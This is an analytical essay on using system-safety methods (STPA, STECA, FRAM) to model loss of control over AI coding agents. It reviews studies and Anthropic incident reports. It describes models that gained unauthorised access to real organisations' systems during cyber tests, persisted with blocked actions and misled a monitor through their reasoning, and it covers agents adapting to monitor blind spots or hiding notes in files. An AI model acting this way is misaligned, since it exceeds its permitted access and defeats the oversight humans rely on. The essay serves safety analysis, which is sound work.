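The calendar agent can change only what its three tools reach, but AI companies also run coding agents that edit the companies' own software, which can include the programs that test and monitor AI models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues ask how a company could lose control of such an agent. They mean that people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. Mylius had earlier applied STPA to a coding agent at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models.

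Carlucci and colleagues had no inside access to any company. They instead constructed a hypothetical, generic developer from laws and from documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. This developer already reviews code by hand, monitors its agents, and runs at least some of them in restricted environments. The researchers looked for what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

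The analysis begins with six losses: intellectual property, the integrity of the company's ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. All six are losses to the company, so if the agent's code injured someone outside it, the injury would count only through its effects on the company. Carlucci and colleagues chose this boundary deliberately, since they treat society as a separate stakeholder with its own losses, but a regulator would have to start from a different list.

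They follow one of their eight hazards in detail, a mismatch between the safeguards and the actual abilities or autonomy of the model in use. The corresponding constraint has three layers. The safeguards must always be strong enough for the model. If they are not, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model and audit what it did.

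A company can check the first layer only if it knows what the model can do. Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which the controller underestimates an AI because new abilities have emerged or because the AI performed below its ability in tests.

### A stop command that arrives too late

The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team at the top, a software engineer below it, and the coding agent below the engineer. The agent acts on the codebase. The controllers have seven control actions between them.

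| Controller | Control action | Unsafe to give when | Unsafe to withhold when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight team | Stop the agent | The agent is working normally | Its output is harmful |
| Oversight team | Replace its output with a trusted model's | The output is normal | The output is harmful |
| Engineer | Stop the agent | The agent is working normally | It no longer responds in chat |
| Engineer | Give instructions in chat | The agent is working normally | It is not doing the task as specified |
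| Engineer | Change its permissions | The permissions already fit the task | They exceed what the task needs |
| Agent | Write code | The code contains security flaws or other harmful content | The engineer has given a valid task |
| Agent | Run commands | The commands go beyond the task | The task needs them |

Including timing errors, there are 22 unsafe control actions, six of them the agent's. A single entry covers every kind of harmful code the agent could write, much as one entry covered every dangerous command from the network in the formation-flight study. Most of the analysis concerns the people who are supposed to notice harmful code.

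In one timing error, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues highlight two scenarios that lead to this. In one, the team sees the problem at once, but the company's procedure for approving a shutdown takes too long. In the other, the warning sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team. They also list scenarios in which routine data hides the warning, or automated systems have already picked up the output.

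The two main scenarios need different remedies. Let f be the time the warning takes to reach the team, p the time the team takes to decide, and e the time the command takes to work. If the damage becomes irreversible after a time T, the command is in time only if

f + p + e < T

Rehearsing the shutdown procedure reduces p but not f. In the documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, human review began about 30 minutes after an agent's session ended, and some sessions lasted all day. If an agent made a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour session, a reviewer might first see it seven and a half hours later. Even an instant decision would then be too late for damage that spread within an hour.

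Carlucci and colleagues consider a closely related hazard, in which the agent works faster than its overseers can react. They propose slowing the agent down or holding its output in a buffer until the overseers catch up. Output held in the buffer can't do damage outside it until someone releases it. Like the radiation machine's interlock, the buffer works whatever the agent is aiming for. But it covers only output that passes through it, and reviewers still have to recognise harmful code.

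The scenarios came partly from a language model. One instance drafted about 250, and another grouped them into a few dozen general types. Carlucci and colleagues call these candidates, and expect that other analysts would have drawn a different diagram.

### Responsibilities with no named owner

The same study applied two companion methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a system while it is still a description. It starts from a concept of operations, a document that sets out who is in charge of what, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive. AI companies don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic developer. They then checked whether each control loop was complete, whether someone held each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers could coordinate.

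The resulting model has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and the check found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Public information was fairly complete on enforcement, such as access controls, monitoring and code review, but much less complete on who sets the policies being enforced. Four responsibilities had no named owner: maintaining the policy on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing a model when confidence in it falls, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, but outsiders cannot tell who in a company would send it.

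Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive can allow a model into internal use before its audit is complete, but that nobody has the matching authority to reduce its use. Their own table weakens this finding, because it shows that the same executive can restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling. A narrower gap remains, because it is unclear who can pause a model that is already running.

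A company may have assigned a responsibility internally even if its public documents don't mention it. STECA's second pass therefore compares each requirement with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marks it as evidenced, violated or unknown. An auditor can then ask about the unknowns.

### Controls that weaken through ordinary use

The other companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for trouble that arises when every control works and everyone does their job within the normal range. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns:

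- **Drift:** permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the volume of code grows faster than the reviewers' time.
- **Model upgrades:** a new model behaves differently from the first day, while the monitors are still set for the old one.
- **Saturation:** the agent's code and tests become the standard against which people judge its later work.
- **Anchoring:** a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of a change with the code, and ends up confirming the explanation instead of examining the change.

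Drift can weaken the combined controls much more than any single one, because the same pressures affect them all. Cost-cutting similarly weakened several controls at Bhopal. Suppose code review, automated tests and monitoring each independently miss 10% of harmful changes. Together they miss 0.1³, or 0.1%. If drift triples each miss rate to 30%, the combined rate rises 27-fold, to 2.7%. It is higher still if the controls share blind spots.

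FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how work is supposed to go, so their patterns are hypotheses. A company could test them against its own records, for example by tracking the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of code per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries of such figures and give the details to an auditor in confidence.

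### An AI whose goals differ from those its controller assumes

Barrett and colleagues start from the properties of AI instead of from one company's controls. They consider a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system that contains an AI, and tabulate how those people could lose control during operation. An engineer can read the table from hazard to cause, while a policymaker can start from a property such as deception and see what it might lead to. These are some of its rows, in shortened form:

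| Control action | Cause of lost control | Property of AI behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI running, or use the kill switch | The AI has different goals from those its controller assumes, and obeys only commands that do not interfere with them | Outer misalignment, agency, situational awareness |
| Constrain the system | Regulators' safety constraints are missing or inadequate | AI development outpaces regulation |
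| Constrain the system | The system goes into use without adequate constraints | The AI's high value creates dependency |
| Constrain the system | The AI gives the sensors inaccurate information | Deception |

The first row is the most relevant to internal optimisers. The unsafe control action is leaving the AI running when people should stop it. Barrett and colleagues describe several ways people could misjudge the AI's goals. The developers may have rewarded the wrong thing (outer misalignment), training may have produced a misaligned mesa-optimiser, or the AI may be deceptively aligned and behave well only in tests. In each case, the tests before release fail to reveal the misalignment, just as the simulator did not reveal the difference between the two insulin agents.

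The control loop has no sensor for an AI's goals, so during operation the supervisors have to judge the AI by its behaviour. Barrett and colleagues, who studied this phase, regard interpretability and tests for deception as more suitable for development.

Their worked example shows how limited that feedback can be. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag bomb threats, and its supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose the agent has missed one threat in every 10,000 unflagged conversations. A sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a missed threat. Even if the supervisors found one, they wouldn't know whether the agent had misread the conversation or was pursuing a different goal.

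Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not attempt to address alignment or to decide whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. They also leave open whether it would apply to an AI far more capable than people, and there can be no evidence on this yet. The table leaves the hazard as a placeholder, "System safety constraint X not met", so an analyst can use it as a prompt but still has to analyse the particular system.

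### Tests that reached real systems

Incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, involved both failed safeguards and a model that behaved in ways its developers had not expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each happened during a test of cybersecurity skills that required the model to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

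| Model | How its reasoning described the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company, but part of the exercise | The target's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Simulated at first, then real | It stopped its attack |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | The session timed out |

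In STPA's terms, the causes fall into three groups: missing feedback, wrong process models and the AI model's own conduct. This grouping is an illustration, not Anthropic's analysis.

The missing feedback began with the internet connection, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew was open. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that checking the internet routes beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The first incident took place in January 2026. Anthropic began its review in July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and didn't find the January case until August because its first search had missed some of the records.

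Feedback from the model also failed. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, using a command the testers had provided for that purpose. Another misconfiguration kept the command from working, and the testers had not noticed.

The testers were the first to have a wrong process model. They believed the environment was sealed, and they told the AI models so in the instructions. An STPA entry would be "The testers start the test while the environment is connected to the internet", with the false belief as its cause.

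Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. In its reasoning, it correctly described the company as real but treated it as a permitted target. When Anthropic replayed the run with altered information, correcting the belief about permission largely corrected the behaviour. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the share to zero.

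Better information was not enough to keep Mythos 5 inside its test environment. When separate copies of the model were given the evidence from its run one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning recognised this in only about 1% of its actions. At one decision point, stronger evidence led the model to acknowledge that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

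Anthropic attributes this conduct to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A clear reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Training may partly explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it was legitimately blocked. It released a version trained without these tasks, which employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the behaviour. In a diagram of the training process, their removal would be an unsafe control action by the developers, based on feedback that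 understated the risk.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models appeared to believe that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. Any STPA that treats a language model as a controller faces a similar problem, because engineers have only indirect evidence of the model's process model, whereas they can read a door controller's from its memory.

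Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts at concealment, so the incidents are not evidence of an internal optimiser with a secret objective. But Anthropic was assessing its own products. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents itself. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers received employee-level access in October for safety reviews.

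A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, regardless of the models' beliefs or goals. The testers thought they had this bound on the models' actions, but nobody had verified it. Isolation can fail even when it is in place, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw. Some tests also need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions in a separate test.

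### Whether safety belongs to the model or the system

The software engineer Jeffrey Snover would emphasise the environment. He wrote *AI Safety Is a Category Error* in 2026 after attending a STAMP workshop at MIT. Its central claim is that AI is a component, and that "Systems can be safe or unsafe. Components cannot." He compares a model to a hard disk. A hospital that keeps its patient records on a single disk has an unsafe system, but the same disk may be part of a safe system if disks in distant data centres hold copies.

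Another of his examples is a model that the system restricts to outputting "hot dog" or "not hot dog", however intelligent the model is and whatever it is "thinking". The same model could be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in an emergency room with no doctor present.

The Anthropic incidents partly support Snover, since one flaw in the surroundings made every model dangerous. But the models' own properties also mattered. When Anthropic simulated similar tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Opus 5 in 31%. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so these are not rates for ordinary use, but the difference is still a reason for an engineer to prefer Opus 5 as a component.

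Snover's position is closer to this than his title suggests. He wants AI researchers to measure how often models fail and in what ways, so that engineers can design around the failures. Sean Fillingham, who worked on both the Carlucci and Barrett studies, makes a milder version of the argument. He follows STAMP in considering work on model failures important but incomplete.

The comparison with a hard disk is weakest for coding agents. A disk cannot redesign the array it belongs to, but a coding agent may work on software that contains its own safeguards, and can then change the system that is supposed to make it safe.

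### A component that adapts to its controls

An AI agent might behave differently depending on its controls, and this changes how engineers should measure those controls. Most other components are no more likely to fail when they are unmonitored. For example, turning off the sensor doesn't make a worn door motor more likely to jam.

Suppose harmful actions come in three kinds, and a monitor catches 99% of the first, 95% of the second and 60% of the third. If kind i makes up a share qᵢ of the harmful actions and the monitor catches a fraction cᵢ of it, the monitor misses

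Σ qᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

of them overall. With equal shares, that is about 15%. But if the agent shifts towards whatever the monitor catches least often, all its harmful actions will be of the third kind, and the monitor will miss 40%. Raising the second figure from 95% to 99% would improve the average and leave this worst case unchanged. STPA's habit of assuming worst-case conditions is therefore useful here, provided that the analyst counts the agent's response to its controls among those conditions.

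FRAM attributes variation to people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an agent that deliberately adapts to evade monitoring would violate that premise. STPA can better account for such an agent. The scenarios Carlucci and colleagues list include misleading feedback and a controlled process that works around a restriction. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI may have a process model of its human controller, so each would be predicting the other.

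The Anthropic study contains mild signs of adaptation. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. In a limited number of replays with a filter on its actions, it often responded to a blocked action by trying a similar one, which the filter also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack instead.

Feedback can also mislead when the model has no plan to deceive. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviewed actions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. This resembles the anchoring that Carlucci and colleagues describe in human reviewers, and it suggests that a monitor should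 also judge actions separately from their explanation. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably.

Organisations already control capable people who have interests of their own, which is one reason for optimism. Barrett and colleagues point out that a chief executive directs thousands of employees who collectively know far more, and that engineers have applied STPA to such hierarchies. Employees adapt to their controls too, yet a company can often manage without a guarantee about anyone's objectives. For example, one that requires two signatures on a payment doesn't need to know whether either signer is honest.

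Barrett and colleagues qualify their own analogy by noting that AI may differ in speed, optimisation pressure and the scale of deception. The late stop command already shows the effect of speed. Optimisation pressure matters because an employee may try a few ways around a rule, whereas training can try a vast number and reinforce whatever scores well. Anthropic's incidents provide mixed evidence for this. The company found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

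Using copies of the same model undermines the two-signature rule. Suppose one employee in a hundred would approve a fraudulent payment. If a company picks two employees independently, both will approve it about once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose one model in a hundred would approve it, and the company uses two copies of the same model. If the copies always decide alike, the second signature adds no protection, and the fraud succeeds once in a hundred cases. Carlucci and colleagues report that companies recognise a similar risk when an agent and its monitor share an underlying design.

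If an AI were too capable for any control structure to contain, Barrett and colleagues think that modelling it could still be worthwhile, because the analysis might convince its designers not to build it. But to decide that, the designers would need to estimate its abilities realistically before they could test it.

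## Whether an STPA hazard list is complete and repeatable

A guarantee built on STPA covers only the hazards that the analysts thought of. In the formation flight, for example, the safety pilot watches for jet wash because somebody listed it. A Google presentation at SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep online services running, described the method's output as a comprehensive list of "all the ways a system can have a loss". Leveson and Thomas claim provable completeness only for the four types of unsafe control action (UCA). Judging a real analysis requires checking whether it finds the hazards that later cause trouble, and whether another analyst would find the same ones.

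### Comparisons with other methods

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes one of the better-designed trials. Specialists from the American, European and Brazilian aviation regulators, NASA and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. Flaws had since been found in these systems during operation, but neither group knew about them, so nobody could work backwards from an accident.

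The specialists found real flaws in designs, requirements and operations that the other teams had overlooked. Most also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, although those problems were already known by then. The 11 key findings are the specialists' judgements and include no count of the flaws that STPA missed. They are good evidence that STPA adds something to the standard methods, but not that it finds every flaw. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

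Other comparisons with older methods are less direct. In the image-generator study, FMEA produced as many entries as STPA for data preparation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejects FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees for coding agents without trying them. It argues that fault trees need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have, and that HAZOP assumes a clear design intent. These are reasons to expect gaps in the older methods, but nobody has counted the gaps.

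Human factors researchers have scored analysts' lists of risks against a benchmark list. A risk on both lists is a hit, and one that only the analyst lists is a false alarm. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared STPA with three other systems methods on a hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the best overall score. But only one analyst used each method, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the analyst's skill.

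*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) is less favourable to STPA. It compared STPA with two of the same alternatives, using a group of participants for each method. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but all three methods matched the benchmark only weakly to moderately, with no significant difference between them.

A benchmark is also the product of an analysis. If its compilers overlooked a hazard, an analyst who finds it is scored as raising a false alarm, and one who misses it isn't penalised. Comparing the results with real events, as the aviation trial did, avoids this problem but covers only hazards that have already led to such events.

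### Google's outages

Google has tried STPA on failures of its own services. Mylius cites a 2021 Google report by Tim Falzone and John Thomas on a pilot study in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching them at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

That is a good return on a small investment, but it doesn't show what share of incidents the analysis would have prevented. Four out of five would be much more impressive than four out of forty. The engineers also knew which incidents had happened when they judged what an earlier analysis would have prevented.

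*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) gives an example of what STPA can find. A Google program called the rightsizer reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than it has. Cutting the quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the rule for adjusting quotas, but they understood less about the complicated calculation of each service's usage. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and still cut the quota too far.

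This happened in 2021. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a mistaken cut, but the system sent no notice of the pending cut, which went through and caused a significant outage. Falzone and Sloss don't make clear whether the STPA of the rightsizer came before or after the outage, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test. They add that analyses of other Google systems each took engineer-weeks and found hundreds of scenarios before any led to an outage.

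Another Google team used STPA on a programme that curates training materials about generative AI. According to *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, about 50 working hours in total. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive", a more cautious description than the one at SREcon.

### Agreement between analysts

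An analyst has to decide what counts as a controller, where the system ends and how much detail to show, and different decisions lead to different diagrams and hazards. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues regard these differences as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make an analyst's judgements open to inspection. They call their own analysis "exploratory rather than exhaustive". Barrett and colleagues point out that loss scenarios depend on the loss, hazard and unsafe control action, so analysts who choose these differently will also find different scenarios.

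Few studies have measured how much analysts disagree. In the 2022 study, participants repeated their analyses on a second occasion, and each person's two lists agreed only weakly to moderately. Lists from two different people are unlikely to agree more closely.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton measured agreement between 30 experts who spent 180 hours analysing accidents. One of the three methods was CAST, which uses the same kind of control diagram as STPA to investigate accidents. Agreement was again weak to moderate, although significantly higher for CAST than for the other two methods. STPA analysts may well agree less, because an accident investigator knows what went wrong.

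Drawing the diagram is part of the difficulty. Google found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach most engineers to choose a useful level of detail. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project in which talented engineers applied STPA to an important information system for several years without getting the expected results. An auditor compared their work with the steps and documents required by J3307, the industry standard for STPA. An audit like this can find a skipped step, but a team can complete every step and still leave a controller out of the diagram.

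Disagreement can be useful, because it gives a rough idea of how much both analysts have missed. Suppose two analysts work independently and find n₁ and n₂ scenarios, of which m are the same. If every scenario is equally easy to find, the total is about

n₁n₂/m

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. If two analysts find 40 and 30 scenarios, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 50. They have found 46 different scenarios between them, so about four remain to be found. But the calculation can't account for scenarios that both analysts miss for the same reason. If neither knew about a radio link that creates another 20 scenarios, the estimate would still be 50, although the true total would be 70.

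### Language models as analysts

Some researchers hoped that language models would reduce the labour of STPA and its dependence on one person's knowledge. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, used ChatGPT to analyse an emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and compared the results with published expert analyses. ChatGPT was too unreliable on its own, but experts who worked with it over repeated exchanges could get better results than experts alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA produced more relevant but less comprehensive answers.

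*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* shows that long hazard lists are now cheap to produce. With the help of GPT-4o, the researchers identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for an app that recommends walking trails. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not have anticipated some of the hazards, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas.

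The researchers then merged the 1,159 hazards into 50 and designed controls for three of them. Merging can hide differences that matter. One of the 50 covers trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", but the app would need a map of protected land to avoid sensitive areas and a weather forecast to avoid hazardous conditions.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested the quality of such entries. They gave GPT-4o the *Handbook*'s losses, hazards and control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and people familiar with STPA graded what it wrote.

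| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The result in the second row is weaker than it looks, because the input included some hazards from the *Handbook*'s other examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these rather than the brake hazards. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The graders marked all 22 as correct and useful, which suggests that they did not check whether each scenario related to the diagram.

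The grades also measure only whether the entries are right, not how many hazards are missing, so a model that wrote ten excellent entries and overlooked the most dangerous hazard would get full marks. The same study did uncover an omission by the method's own experts. A radiation-therapy example in the *Handbook* lists exposing a bystander to radiation as a hazard but does not link it to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient", and GPT-4o suggested the link.

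### STPA of the tool that performs STPA

A tool that writes hazard analyses can cause harm, for instance by citing a safety standard that does not exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, therefore applied STPA to their own tool. The controllers in this analysis include the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer in charge. One unsafe control action is emailing a report that contains unresolved errors.

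The result is a set of 29 principles. Twenty-one govern the analysis the model writes, which must, for example, cover all four types of unsafe control action and make every constraint testable. The other eight govern the tool that calls the model. For example, the tool must log every call, record which model version it used, and treat the system description as untrusted input.

In this tool, the model writes the losses, hazards and control structure in its own way. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one.

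#### What the principles changed

To test whether the principles improved the model's behaviour, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations or overconfident verdicts, and graded the responses from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 without any principles, 1.05 with generic instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 analysis principles. Adding the eight machinery principles did not raise the score, which Tetteh and colleagues expected because single requests do not test logging or export controls.

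Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether models would arrive at the principles by analysing the tool. A program searched each analysis for phrases that matched a principle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight machinery principles. GPT-4o and its smaller version covered 12 analysis principles and three machinery principles. They conclude that a capable model can derive the principles from the tool's design.

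This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the models had all 29 principles in their instructions. The same objection applies to a second tool, a code reviewer, for which the stronger pair again covered all eight. Two controls partly address this objection. Under the same instructions, analyses of an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system covered none of the eight, so the models were not simply repeating them. The weaker pair also covered more principles without the instructions, 14 and six, than with them. But Tetteh and colleagues do not report results without the instructions for the stronger pair, which produced the main result.

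The scoring is uncertain too. When another language model judged the same kind of coverage, its agreement with the phrase search was κ = 0.39. This measure is defined as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. No safety engineers have yet scored the analyses, and Tetteh and colleagues call this the most important missing check.

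#### The same system, five times as many entries

The comparison between models is more informative about completeness. Each model analysed the same tool from the same description under the same settings. The third column of the table is calculated from the second, because the program creates four slots for each control action.

| Model | Slots for unsafe control actions | Control actions in the model's diagram | Analysis principles covered | Machinery principles covered |
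|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 12 | 9 of 21 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 12 | 12 of 21 | 1 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 32 | 15 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 62 | 17 of 21 | 8 of 8 |

Every table was complete in the sense that the program guarantees, but one was five times as long as another because the models had earlier drawn different diagrams. Some of the 62 control actions may be subdivisions of the 12, so the longer table does not necessarily contain five times as many hazards.

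Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced exactly 128 slots on each of three runs, but that number could still be wrong, because a consistent analyst can leave out the same controller every time.

The wording of the input also affected the results. Tetteh and colleagues described the tool in 66, 227 and 490 words, without adding components to the longer versions. The resulting analyses listed 60, 48 and 80 unsafe control actions, respectively. The shortest description left out the part of the tool that compares different models' answers, and the principle governing that part was missing from the analysis.

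Comparing two lists is difficult because analysts can use different names for the same thing, so any study of agreement between analysts, human or otherwise, depends on a rule for matching entries. An early version of the tool reported complete disagreement when models used different names for the same controllers. The current version matches entries if they share at least 40% of their distinct words. "Door controller" and "door computer" do not match under this rule because they share only one of three distinct words. Matching by meaning raised agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry.

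### A full table for an incomplete diagram

The table of unsafe control actions has four slots for each control action in the diagram, one for each type of error. Filling every slot shows that the analyst considered every type of error for those actions. But the table has no slots for control actions that exist in the real system and are missing from the diagram, so a full table can still omit them.

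A filled slot may also be incomplete. The train-door table had two entries for withholding the "open" command, one for a person caught in the doors and one for an emergency stop. Tetteh and colleagues' program creates a single slot for that combination, so a model could write one entry and leave out the other.

STPA provides a check on the diagram, since every safety constraint must have a controller responsible for it. This reveals when a controller that should exist doesn't. But if the known controllers already account for every constraint, the check won't reveal an additional, unknown one.

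Suppose a supplier has fitted the metro train with a maintenance unit that can open the doors by radio, and the railway's analysts don't know about it. Even if they filled in all 32 rows for the door controller correctly, and engineers proved that the controller never opens the doors while the train is moving, the maintenance unit could still do so.

The analysis would still be of some use, because the hazard is defined as doors open on a moving train, regardless of what opened them. A mechanical lock that engages whenever the wheels turn would block both the radio command and the known one, while a check on the door controller's commands would block only the known one. The lock works even if the diagram is incomplete, provided that the maintenance unit cannot release it.

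Unlike the maintenance unit, an internal optimiser is inside a box that the analyst has already drawn. If the network can act only through its known outputs, the optimiser adds no commands to the table. For the drone that dives when it sees an orange trail marker, the analyst can write "the agent dives when it is close to the ground" without knowing about the marker. But the analyst will probably miss the cause, because the fourth step of STPA, which covers causes, has no procedure for listing every fact that might trigger a learned habit. Engineers can therefore write a rule against the dive, but they may not think to test the drone with an orange marker in view.

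The table can also be incomplete if the network has an output that nobody recognises as an output. Mylius analyses a coding agent whose memory the company erases between tasks. The agent might pass notes to itself through small changes to files it is allowed to edit. The diagram shows the file store as a place to keep code, and Mylius lists its use as hidden memory because he thought of it. Another analyst could fill in every slot in the table for the same diagram and still treat those edits as ordinary work.
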